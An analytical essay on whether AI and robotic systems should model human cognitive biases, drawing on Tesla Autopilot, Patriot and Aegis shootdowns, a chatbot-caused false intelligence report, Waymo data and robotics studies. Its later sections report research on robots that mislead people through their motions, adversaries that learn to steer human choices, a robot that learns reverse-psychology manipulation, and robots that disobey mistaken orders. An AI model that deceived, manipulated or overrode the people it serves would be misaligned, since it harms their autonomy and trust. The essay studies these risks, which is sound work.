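Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly a thousand crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. Kahn and colleagues quote its conclusion that the design "was not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement". The agency found that "foreseeable driver misuse" had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

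In 2016, a few weeks before the first fatal US crash with Autopilot, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the system himself. He wrote in an email that he had got so comfortable that he missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls", and added that this was not a recommended use. If the company's president became this inattentive within days or weeks, it was foreseeable that ordinary owners would too.

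This is the strongest evidence among the transport cases that a predictable bias can lead to deaths. However, the bias concerns how much drivers rely on the car, so a model of how they weigh gains and losses would not have captured it. Some of the drivers may also have falsely believed that the car could handle everything. Tesla sold a more advanced package under the name "Full Self-Driving Capability", although it too required constant supervision. Drivers who look away because of that false belief need correct information, while those who know better need something else, perhaps an alarm.

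Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver turns on automatic steering, and suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The suspension rule is a very simple, continually updated model of the driver's reliance on the system, since it uses past inattention to predict future inattention. It is also the closest example in these cases of the approach being argued for. It is unclear whether the rule works. Owners could ignore some of the new safety features, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate.

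The agency opened another investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and steered into oncoming lanes. Among other things, it asked how much warning drivers had and whether they had time to step in. If a car swerves with half a second's notice, even a perfectly attentive driver may be unable to prevent a crash. A system that keeps drivers watching the road would not fix this, however well it modelled their behaviour.

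Like all accident evidence, the Tesla figures leave out the trips that ended safely, because nobody investigates them. Suppose drivers were inattentive in 90% of crashes. If they are inattentive for only 30% of ordinary driving, inattention multiplies the risk of a crash by about 21. If they are also inattentive for 90% of ordinary driving, it doesn't raise the risk at all. The crash records would look the same in both cases. Experiments on reliance make it far more believable that inattention raises the risk, but we can't work out from the 13 fatal crashes how large the effect is, or how many crashes Autopilot prevented.

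The same problem affects the choice of cases. Many products must have been built on wrong assumptions about their users without hurting anyone, because the wrong assumption never coincided with a faulty sensor. Investigators also know the outcome before they look for mistakes, and in most disasters they can find someone who might have acted differently.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them with or without human approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. The system had misclassified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

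In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and criticised the system's displays, software and operating philosophy. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. According to Kahn and colleagues, training relied on rote drills and taught operators to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved the engagement.

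Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias. But whether the operators' trust was unreasonable depends on how often the alarms were right, which depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft were in the sky. The Defense Science Board noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system observes friendly aircraft a million times, mistakes them for missiles once in every 100,000 observations, and correctly identifies all ten real missiles that also arrive, it raises 20 alarms. Half of those alarms are false, even though the system almost never misidentifies a friendly aircraft.

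An operator who knew this would have good reason to look for other evidence before firing. But one who had only heard that the system was extremely accurate might sensibly approve every alarm, particularly if waiting could mean that a missile destroys the battery. Poor training and missing information therefore explain the shootdowns at least as well as bias does. Wood and Rebera (2026) make a similar point about human control in general in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Besides automation bias, they list other reasons human supervision can fail. The supervisor may understand the machine poorly, be unable to monitor every step, or be physically too slow to intervene.

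A model of the operators, even a single number, could still have been useful to the Army. Instructors could have slipped false alarms into exercises and counted how many the crews approved. If crews approved nearly all of them, the people planning the deployment would have learned that requiring approval offered almost no protection, and could have changed the training or the rules for firing. It is doubtful that adding the number to Patriot's software would also have helped, since the system would still have needed a better way to recognise a Tornado.

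The US Navy's Aegis system has similar automatic modes, but several sailors help to identify each radar track, even when the system could do it alone. Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias towards the human, in contrast to the Army's bias towards the machine. This approach did not prevent a much deadlier mistake in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft.

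The Vincennes crew were already fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The Navy's investigators concluded that crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected, an error the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". Among these cases, this one shows the clearest sign of a cognitive bias in the strict sense, because the crew had the correct information and erred in the direction of their expectations.

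The bias had nothing to do with how people value gambles, and relying more on the machine would have helped. A system designed on the expectation that a crew under attack would see attackers everywhere might have emphasized the fact that contradicted them, for example by announcing that the aircraft was climbing. This is the strongest historical argument for building a model of bias into a running system. But a display that always showed clearly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would have provided much of the same benefit without needing a model of what the crew was thinking.

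The comparison between the two systems is too loose to show how far to trust machines, because they were used in different wars, against different threats, and with different numbers of friendly and civilian aircraft nearby. The Navy's approach was also less cautious than the contrast implies. According to a 1991 training manual for sailors quoted by Kahn and colleagues, if time was short and an aircraft did not identify itself correctly, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

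### A false report about a Chinese ship

These accidents killed between one and a few hundred people each. Premise 4 extends to catastrophes such as a war between major powers, for which there is almost no record to study. The closest recent case became public on 18 September 2026, when *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation, revealed that a false intelligence report had circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

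*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of how an analyst at Special Operations Command produced the report. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look like the product of conventional analysis.

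The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board the ship. Shortly before the planned interception, officials took a closer look at the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's error and called the operation off. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is also unclear what made the officials look again. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions.

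The report created a real danger, but one of these sources overstated it by saying that the report had "almost started a war". For war to start, soldiers would have had to board the ship, someone to resist or retaliate, and both governments to keep escalating. If one such boarding in ten led to shooting, and one such shooting in twenty led to war, the operation would have carried a one in 200 chance of war. That is an appalling risk to take over misidentified cargo. Nobody knows the true figures or can infer them from a boarding that never happened.

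A more basic problem with using the episode as evidence for the argument is that the chatbot was wrong about a ship's cargo, not about what a person would do. It was the military that wrongly assumed something about people, namely that whoever writes a finished intelligence report has checked its sources. According to CNN, US military and intelligence agencies share no single standard for verifying information produced by AI. Readers who did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo had little reason to be suspicious, so their problem was missing information.

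The analyst is more likely to have been biased, and Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but it is a guess, because we do not know how reliable the chatbot had been, whether the analyst tried to check its answer, or what training the analyst had received. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data comes from.

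A chatbot with a model of the analyst might have predicted that its answer would go unchecked, and refused to write it up as a finished report. But the military could get most of this benefit from rules that apply to everyone. It could label text written by AI, attach the sources for each claim, and have a second analyst read them before any aircraft takes off. Palantir made a change of this kind to Maven, which the US military uses to help select targets. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to Keating, outdated data in the system was the likely reason, although Maven's role is still in question. Palantir's upgrades, which do not address the user's psychology, are meant to make the system review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target.

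If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese commanders would have had to decide how to respond, and their attitudes to risk would have mattered. Prospect theory suggests that people facing a loss will gamble to avoid it, which would make retaliation more likely than a rational model predicts. But of the theory's main predictions, this one replicated worst across countries, and laboratory bets are weak evidence about a government in a crisis. No machine tried to predict China's response in the reported events. The episode therefore shows how a false claim from an AI system can bring two nuclear powers closer to a clash, but not whether misjudging people's attitudes to risk could do so.

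People did catch the error, which counts in favour of human oversight, but this is a single, selected case. CNN's sources could describe the mistake because officials had discovered it. A similar mistake that nobody discovered would still be treated as sound intelligence. The officials also had time to catch the error, because intercepting a ship takes considerable preparation and they could call it off at any point before the boarding. A Patriot crew that sees a missile heading for its own position may have less than a minute to respond.

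## Ways to be safe without an explicit model of bias

Boeing fixed the 737 MAX by having its software compare two sensors, and Uber went back to putting two people in each test car. Neither change added a model of human bias. Premise 5 is that explicit models of bias prevent more harm than the alternatives. For that to be true, they must prevent more harm than the best alternative, not just more than a car designed as if everyone were rational. Some alternatives learn people's behaviour from data. Others plan for prediction errors, or change the task so that less depends on predicting people.

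### Learning from traffic

A learned predictor is a program, usually a neural network, that estimates what people will do from records of what others have done. If 70% of drivers stop in a certain situation, a network with enough examples will predict a 70% chance of stopping, whether those drivers are rational, biased or distracted. Unlike prospect theory, it also doesn't require information about what each driver stands to gain or lose, which a car can rarely get.

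Driverless cars generally predict what other road users will do from where they have just been. A neural network combines the recent track of each vehicle and pedestrian with a map of the lanes and signals. It then produces several paths that each might take over the next few seconds, with a probability for each path, and planning software chooses a manoeuvre that stays clear of the likely ones. *MotionLM* (2023), by Seff and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes one such predictor. It breaks movement into small steps and predicts the next step of several road users together, much as a language model predicts the next word.

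At the yellow light, a network can use cues that a model of risk attitudes leaves out, such as speed, distance and braking. A driver doing 50 km/h who is 40 metres from the stop line can still stop by braking fairly gently, at about 2.4 metres per second squared. At 20 metres, stopping takes twice that deceleration, so a driver who hasn't started to brake by then will probably run the light, whatever their attitude to risk.

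The weakness of learned predictors is that they depend on what the data contain. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simulated merge. A robot car with trucks ahead needed to move left in front of a simulated driver, who would slow down to make room. One version of the car modelled the driver as maximising a reward, and learned only how much the driver cared about things like making progress and avoiding other cars. Another predicted the driver with a neural network, without that assumption.

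The robot with the theory merged in front from the start, because the theory predicted that the other driver would slow down to avoid a crash. The robot using the network let the other car pass, because the network had learned from drivers whom the robot barely affected. Collecting more data while driving did not help, since the robot never tried the merge and so never saw anyone make room for it. The network caught up only when the researchers gave it data from the best possible merges, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

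The researchers then simulated drivers who didn't fit the theory because they had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or tried to stay in front of the robot. The robot with the theory still did at least as well as the one with the network, but not because it predicted better. It wrongly expected the aggressive driver to yield, so it merged, which happened to compensate for a planner that didn't look far enough ahead. On a real road, cutting in front of a driver who isn't going to yield is dangerous. Swamy and colleagues expect that networks would usually do better given enough data of the right kind.

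The theory in the comparison was that drivers are rational. The experiment therefore supports giving a predictor some structure when data are scarce, but that structure doesn't have to describe a bias.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest set of results from cars that drive without anyone at the wheel. Through June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five US areas. Compared with its estimate for human drivers over the same distance, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes varied a good deal by type:

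| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The company calculated these figures itself, using crashes that it must report to regulators. The human estimate comes from police records, adjusted for where the cars drive and for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. IIHS, the insurance industry's road safety institute, found a similar but smaller difference over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then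 You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, although Waymo itself reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

None of this shows that Waymo's cars model human bias. Alcohol, fatigue and phones don't impair their driving, so they could be much safer than human drivers even with a mediocre model of human behavior. The figures also compare the cars with human drivers, whereas premise 5 requires comparing the same car with and without a model of bias. Waymo doesn't publish its full driving software, so outsiders can't rule out that it contains such a model, though MotionLM does not.

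Waymo's record limits how much such a model could add. The left turn at the start of the argument takes place at an intersection, and even a perfect model of other drivers could have prevented at most the 15 injury crashes that remained at intersections over 271 million miles. The model might also save time, or prevent crashes in which other vehicles swerve to avoid a Waymo and hit each other. These figures leave out such crashes if nothing touches the Waymo. Deaths are also too rare to conclude much from the record. At the US average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over that distance.

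### Asking a language model

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about people, so a designer might ask it what a person will do instead of collecting data. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people, includes this choice from the large collection of gambles that Peterson and colleagues assembled:

- Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 with a 5% chance.
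- Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 with a 5% chance.

Machine A is worth $24.65 on average and machine B $21.10, so someone who maximises expected reward picks A. With the 1992 median parameters, prospect theory values A at 13.7 and B at 14.7, so it predicts that people pick B.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 predict people's choices in 9,831 problems from this collection. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When the models answered without reasoning, they made different errors, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict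 monkeys' choices instead.

The same models also judged what someone's choice revealed about their preferences. GPT-4o's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers, who also treat other people as nearly rational. A designer who judges a language model's account of people by whether it seems plausible may therefore miss the error, because the designer probably shares it.

Newer models mostly choose rationally themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) recorded how often several models took a gamble over a sure amount:

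| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |

All four were cautious when the two options were equal but otherwise came close to maximising expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) likewise found that models which reason before answering choose much as expected value theory prescribes. In experiments by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), however, more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

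These tests measured what the models chose, not what they predicted people would choose. An economist can maximise expected value and still predict that most customers won't, and a newer model might do the same. The results don't show whether newer models still have the flaw that Liu and colleagues found.

*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) tested predictions of how people would react to new product ideas. The predictions were best when they used the reasons people had actually given, and reasons simulated by a language model often made them worse. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect well enough, but a simulated person might count those ingredients in the product's favour because the product description presented them as a benefit. A manufacturer that asked a language model how pilots would respond to a new alarm could likewise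 get answers that repeat its own assumptions.

Training a language model on people's actual choices works better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 to data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. For participants whose data were held out of training, the resulting model, Centaur, assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the choices they actually made, compared with 57% for established psychological models, including a version of prospect theory. Centaur predicted choices better than these models in every experiment but one. It also predicted people's choices fairly well when the story around a task changed, when the task gained a third option, and in a logical reasoning test unlike anything in its training data.

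*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested the suspicion that Centaur was using shortcuts. The study took four tasks on which Centaur did especially well and replaced their instructions with an instruction to always choose the letter J. The participants never saw this instruction, so a model that followed it would have stopped resembling them. Centaur got worse, but it still predicted the participants' choices better than the psychological models did on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the sequence of earlier choices. It may have relied on patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

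Overlooking instructions matters little when predicting the next choice in a familiar task, but a lot when someone changes the rules. If a hospital told its doctors that the diagnostic system had started to fail, a predictor that overlooks instructions might predict that they would carry on as before. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought, which leaves a designer with little basis for judging where its predictions will fail. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated populations and capture little about differences between individuals.

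### Planning for a wrong prediction

A robot can also respond to its own mistakes in predicting people. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac and colleagues used the noisily rational model but had the robot keep updating the rationality coefficient θ as a measure of how far to trust the model.

Suppose a drone's model predicts that a pedestrian will walk straight to a door, and scores a step towards the door one point higher than a step to the side. The pedestrian would step aside 5% of the time if θ is 3, and half the time if θ is 0. The drone starts by giving the two values equal probability. After one step to the side, Bayes' rule raises the probability that θ is 0 to 91%, and after two, to 99%. The model now predicts that the pedestrian could go almost anywhere, so the drone keeps further away. If the pedestrian starts heading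 for the door again, the drone's confidence can recover.

The drone doesn't need to identify why its prediction was wrong. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a person avoiding an obstacle missing from the drone's model, but the drone would react the same way to a bias. The method would also have partly helped the cup-stacking robot. At the lowest confidence, that robot would assign equal probability to its partner building either tower. It would then reach less readily for the wrong cup, but it still wouldn't predict that most people build the stable tower.

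The method also reacts only after a person has done at least one thing it predicted was unlikely. A drone watching a pedestrian gets several observations a second, but a car that meets a driver at a junction may get its first clear sign that its prediction is wrong when the driver fails to brake. Lower confidence only spreads the prediction over actions the model already includes. It might not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, because Uber's software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible action.

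In worst-case planning, the robot works out everywhere a person could physically get to and stays out of those places, without estimating what the person will probably do. For the left turn, suppose the car needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane. A driver at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in that time, or 80 metres if they accelerate at three metres per second squared. A car that turns only when the nearest oncoming vehicle is more than 80 metres away will avoid a collision with a cautious driver, a reckless one or one who hasn't seen the light, as long as nobody exceeds the assumed limits.

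Waiting for an 80-metre gap takes time. At 50 km/h, such a gap lasts about 5.8 seconds. If oncoming cars arrive at random, one every six seconds on average, the car waits about four seconds for a gap that long, but about 28 seconds if they arrive every two seconds on average.

A robot that avoids everywhere a person could reach may never move in a crowd. Someone who can walk at two metres per second could be anywhere within 2.5 metres after 1.25 seconds. If people stand five metres apart along a narrow corridor, the areas they could reach in that time cover its whole length, so a robot that has to plan more than 1.25 seconds ahead finds no safe path. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. They argued that predicting each person more accurately would not solve it, because a dense crowd may leave no gap unless people step aside for the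 robot, as they do for each other. The robot has to expect some cooperation, but it doesn't need a model of how people weigh risks.

Stopping isn't always safe for a robot, since a car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash behind it. Designers therefore usually plan for a reasonable worst case, for example by assuming that oncoming drivers will stay in their lane. But deciding what is reasonable requires a model of human behavior. If engineers assume that no one will run a red light because a sensible driver wouldn't, they are again relying on people to be sensible, which worst-case planning was meant to avoid.

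### Changing the task

Designers can also limit where and how fast a system operates, so that there is less behaviour to predict. UN Regulation 157, which governs cars that keep themselves in lane without constant supervision, allows drivers to use the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions. Such roads have no left turns across oncoming traffic and nobody walking a bicycle. The first version of the regulation also capped the speed at 60 km/h, though a later amendment raised this to 130 km/h. Limits like these are easy to enforce in software, but a system that works only on motorways is no use for most trips.

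The regulation does contain a model of a human driver, but uses it as a standard for judging the automated car. When another car cuts in, the automated car should avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. The regulation's guidance assumes this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to brake fully. The model includes no attitude to risk and no predictions about the person cutting in. It gives regulators a repeatable test, which they would not get from a manufacturer's claim to have modelled human bias.

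When the car needs its driver to take over, it must give them at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop on its own. Because it can do this, it can tolerate a driver who never responds, and the manufacturer doesn't have to predict how many drivers will respond. Boeing's analysis, by contrast, depended on pilots responding within four seconds.

Clearer warnings are a simpler remedy. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) put people in a driving simulator with an automated car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In some runs the screen displayed an instruction to brake when a collision was less than five seconds away, and in others it showed nothing. Among the 50 people with usable data, trust in the car during a run depended more on the warning than on the amount of traffic. But a change in trust doesn't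 necessarily mean a change in safety. The researchers had also programmed both the fault and the alert, whereas a real car can't warn the driver that it is too close unless it detects the problem.

Training costs more and seems less dependable, since physicians who had practised evaluating AI output critically still did worse with faulty advice. Training also reaches only the people who use a machine, and no company can train every driver or pedestrian its cars will meet.

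### Where an explicit bias model still helps

The approaches fail in different places:

| Approach | Rare events | Scarce data | New users | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | Only if the data include them | Weak | Good if they resemble earlier users | Hard |
| Language model | Uncertain | Can work without task data | Predicts a typical person | Hard |
| Lowering confidence | Reacts after a surprise | Good | Adapts quickly | Moderate |
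| Worst-case planning | Covers everything within its limits | Needs almost none | Treats everyone alike | Easy |
| Limits on use | Removes some of them | Needs almost none | Treats everyone alike | Easy |
| Explicit bias model | Extrapolates, perhaps wrongly | Needs some | Starts from a group average | Formula easy, parameters hard |

Rare behavior is hard to measure with little data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one driver in 10,000 does something dangerous, a company needs about 30,000 observations in which nobody does it. If a robotaxi meets a relevant driver once every hundred miles, Waymo's fleet has already had 2.7 million such encounters. A firm that sells a few robots to a hospital has far less data. It could fit a bias model to a small group, but the model's prediction for the most reckless person in 10,000 would be a guess, so worst-case limits protect better against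 that person.

Designers can now get a model that is as easy to read as a formula, with some of the benefits of an explicit model, without choosing a theory in advance. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports a computer search for short formulas that fit people's choices in the Peterson data. The search rediscovered expected utility theory and prospect theory. Its most accurate formula kept prospect theory's curves for money and probability but depended only on how far each option beat the other. An engineer can read such a formula and check what it predicts for extreme odds, which nobody can do by looking at the weights of a large network.

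An explicit model helps most clearly when the stakes or odds change and nobody has data on the new situation. Suppose drivers face a 5% chance of a red light, and stopping costs them a $30 late fee. With a $500 ticket, the prospect theory model predicts that they will stop, because the risk feels as bad as losing $41. If the city cuts the ticket to $300, the risk feels as bad as losing $25, and the model predicts that they will accelerate. A noisily rational model predicts that most of them will accelerate in both cases. A network trained before the cut has data only on drivers who stop, so a car that relies on it might turn into their path unless it detects in time that they aren't braking.

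That example assumes that the curves measured in students apply to drivers, which is doubtful. It would be safer to start with the theory and correct it with data, as Plonsky and colleagues' hybrid model does. Swamy and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for robots, with less theory and more flexibility as the amount of data grows.

Explicit models also have an advantage when a machine has to work out what someone wants, such as whether a driver would want it to pay a lawyer $550 on their behalf. Predicting the driver's next stop accurately or keeping a safe distance doesn't help with that decision, though the machine could often ask the driver.

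## Dangers of building a model of human bias into a machine

In the cup-stacking task, most people built the stable tower for a certain 20 points rather than take a 20% chance of 105. A robot with a model of this caution can predict which cups its partner will pick up and adapt by reaching for different ones. It can also persuade its partner to choose the unstable tower by changing how it presents that option, or override its partner by building the unstable tower after being asked for the stable one. The argument for bias models is based on prediction and adaptation, but the same model also makes persuading and overriding people easier.

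### Exploiting a predictable person

A robot could use prospect theory to persuade its partner. With median parameters, the theory predicts that people will refuse the unstable tower only if they regard the 20 points as already theirs. A robot trying to get its partner to gamble would therefore avoid describing the points as something the partner could lose, which it could do without lying.

A robot can also mislead people by how it moves. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) analyses a game in which a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. In each round, one of them can carry up to two plates. Both get a point for every plate on the table at the end, but each would rather the other did the carrying. The robot's penalty for carrying plates is 0.2 times the square of the number it carries in a round, and the person's is 0.25 times the square. The person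 doesn't know the robot's penalty.

If the person did know, the robot would carry two plates in each round. It would score 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²), or 2.4, and the person would score 4. But if the robot brings only one plate in the first round, a trusting person concludes that it finds plates hard to carry, and so carries two plates themselves in the second round. The robot then scores 3 − 0.2, or 2.8, and the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 2², or 2. The trick raises the robot's score by 0.4 points and lowers the person's by 2.

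The trusting person wrongly assumes that the robot isn't choosing its actions to influence what people believe. A fully rational person who already thought the robot's cost was probably low would not be fooled. But a fully rational person who had almost no idea of the cost would also end up with 2 points, so the robot can exploit ignorance as well as bias.

Misleading someone doesn't always leave them worse off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a simulated person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, convincing the person that it gave little priority to the goal and that they should take over. The pair did better overall than when the robot always pushed towards the goal. But when the simulated people did not learn from the robot's movements, the trick could backfire.

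The researchers then had ten volunteers balance a virtual pendulum with a robot's help. In some trials, the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start to involve them more. People did more of the work, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. Their agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although that was one of its objectives. They felt they understood the robot's objectives about as well as before. The researchers had programmed the misleading moves directly, so the study shows that such moves work on people, but not that a robot would discover them.

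*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a machine that learned to steer people's choices. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate people's choices, trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network, and then tested the adversary on real people. In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary's goal was to make them prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it controlled the timing. It tended to put rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it, so the person rarely saw them. People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

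In another task, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, yet people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In a third task, people invested money with the adversary. The money tripled, and the adversary then decided how much to return. An adversary trained to keep as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round.

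Participants had only a cent or so at stake each time, so resisting the adversary may not have seemed worth the effort. Still, the experiments show that a fixed quota of equal rewards does not prevent steering. Choosing a learned predictor over a theory of bias does not prevent it either, since Dezfouli and colleagues used a learned predictor and no theory of bias. Nguyen raises the same concern about language models in a survey in the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues, warning that a model able to infer users' beliefs could exploit their psychological vulnerabilities or win trust it doesn't deserve. Worst-case planning needs no such predictions about people, so it gives a machine much less to exploit.

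### Changing what the machine is rewarded for

The best reply to the manipulation objection is that a prediction does no harm unless the machine is rewarded for misusing it. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same kind of model of people to train another adversary to make its earnings and the investor's as equal as possible. The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* illustrates in simulations that a machine with a harmless goal can still learn to manipulate people. A robot advises a person who is searching 15 sites whether to put on heavy protective gear. The robot's only goal is to save the person time and injury, but its model assumes that people who distrust it do the opposite of what it recommends. If trust is 0.25, the model predicts that telling the person to leave the gear off will make them put it on 75%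 of the time. The robot therefore recommends the opposite of the action that best serves its goal. This bad advice lowers trust further, which makes the person more predictable and the manipulation more effective. A robot whose model assumed that distrustful people ignore its advice never did this.

The researchers tried to fix this by giving the robot a bonus whenever its recommendation matched the actual danger, because such matches would raise trust. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. When the person started with low trust of 0.33 and actually used reverse psychology, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but increased the team's average loss from 768 points to 833. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus increased the loss by only about three points. At the last site, the robot still gave reversed advice to people who distrusted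 it, since it had almost no bonus left to gain by earning their trust.

The remedy worked partly because, in this simulation, only good advice could raise trust. If flattery also raised trust, rewarding trust would encourage flattery. Rewarding accurate advice would be safer than rewarding trust, but it is only practical where someone can check the advice afterwards.

Outsiders could also look for manipulation in records of people's choices. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose fitting a very small neural network to each user's behaviour and flagging users whose choices drift outside the normal range. They found that 36% of subjects resisted steering, and that people's earlier behaviour helped predict their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60). Predicting susceptibility could help protect the people most at risk, but it would also help a manipulator choose targets.

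### When the machine has a reason to disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person and tries to satisfy that person's preferences, but has to infer what they are. The paper proves that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot with a correct model can do better by inferring what the person wants and occasionally disobeying.

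Suppose a passenger tells an autonomous taxi each morning to take either the motorway or the back road. The passenger always prefers the same road, but orders the wrong one 20% of the time. A trip on the preferred road is worth 1 point and a trip on the other is worth 0. A taxi that always obeys averages 0.8 points a trip. A taxi that has learned the preference can average 1 point, but only by ignoring the mistaken orders.

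Before the taxi knows the preference, its obedience depends on how rational it thinks passengers are. Suppose 90% of earlier passengers preferred the motorway, and a new passenger orders the back road. If the taxi thinks passengers order the right road 80% of the time, the odds that this one really prefers the motorway are

9 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 2.25 to 1

or 69%, so it refuses the first order it receives. If it thinks they are right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, and it obeys. A taxi that assumes 80% when the truth is 95% therefore refuses an order that has a 68% chance of being right.

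Milli and colleagues suggest a more obedient method called maximum likelihood. The robot ignores what it expected beforehand and looks for the preference that makes the person's orders most probable. After one order for the back road, the taxi infers a preference for the back road, whether the error rate is 5% or 20%. They prove that a robot using this method acts the same way even if it misjudges how noisy the person is. It also obeys the first order if that order would be best under some preference it considers possible, provided its estimates can't grow without limit. But the taxi throws away useful information about earlier passengers.

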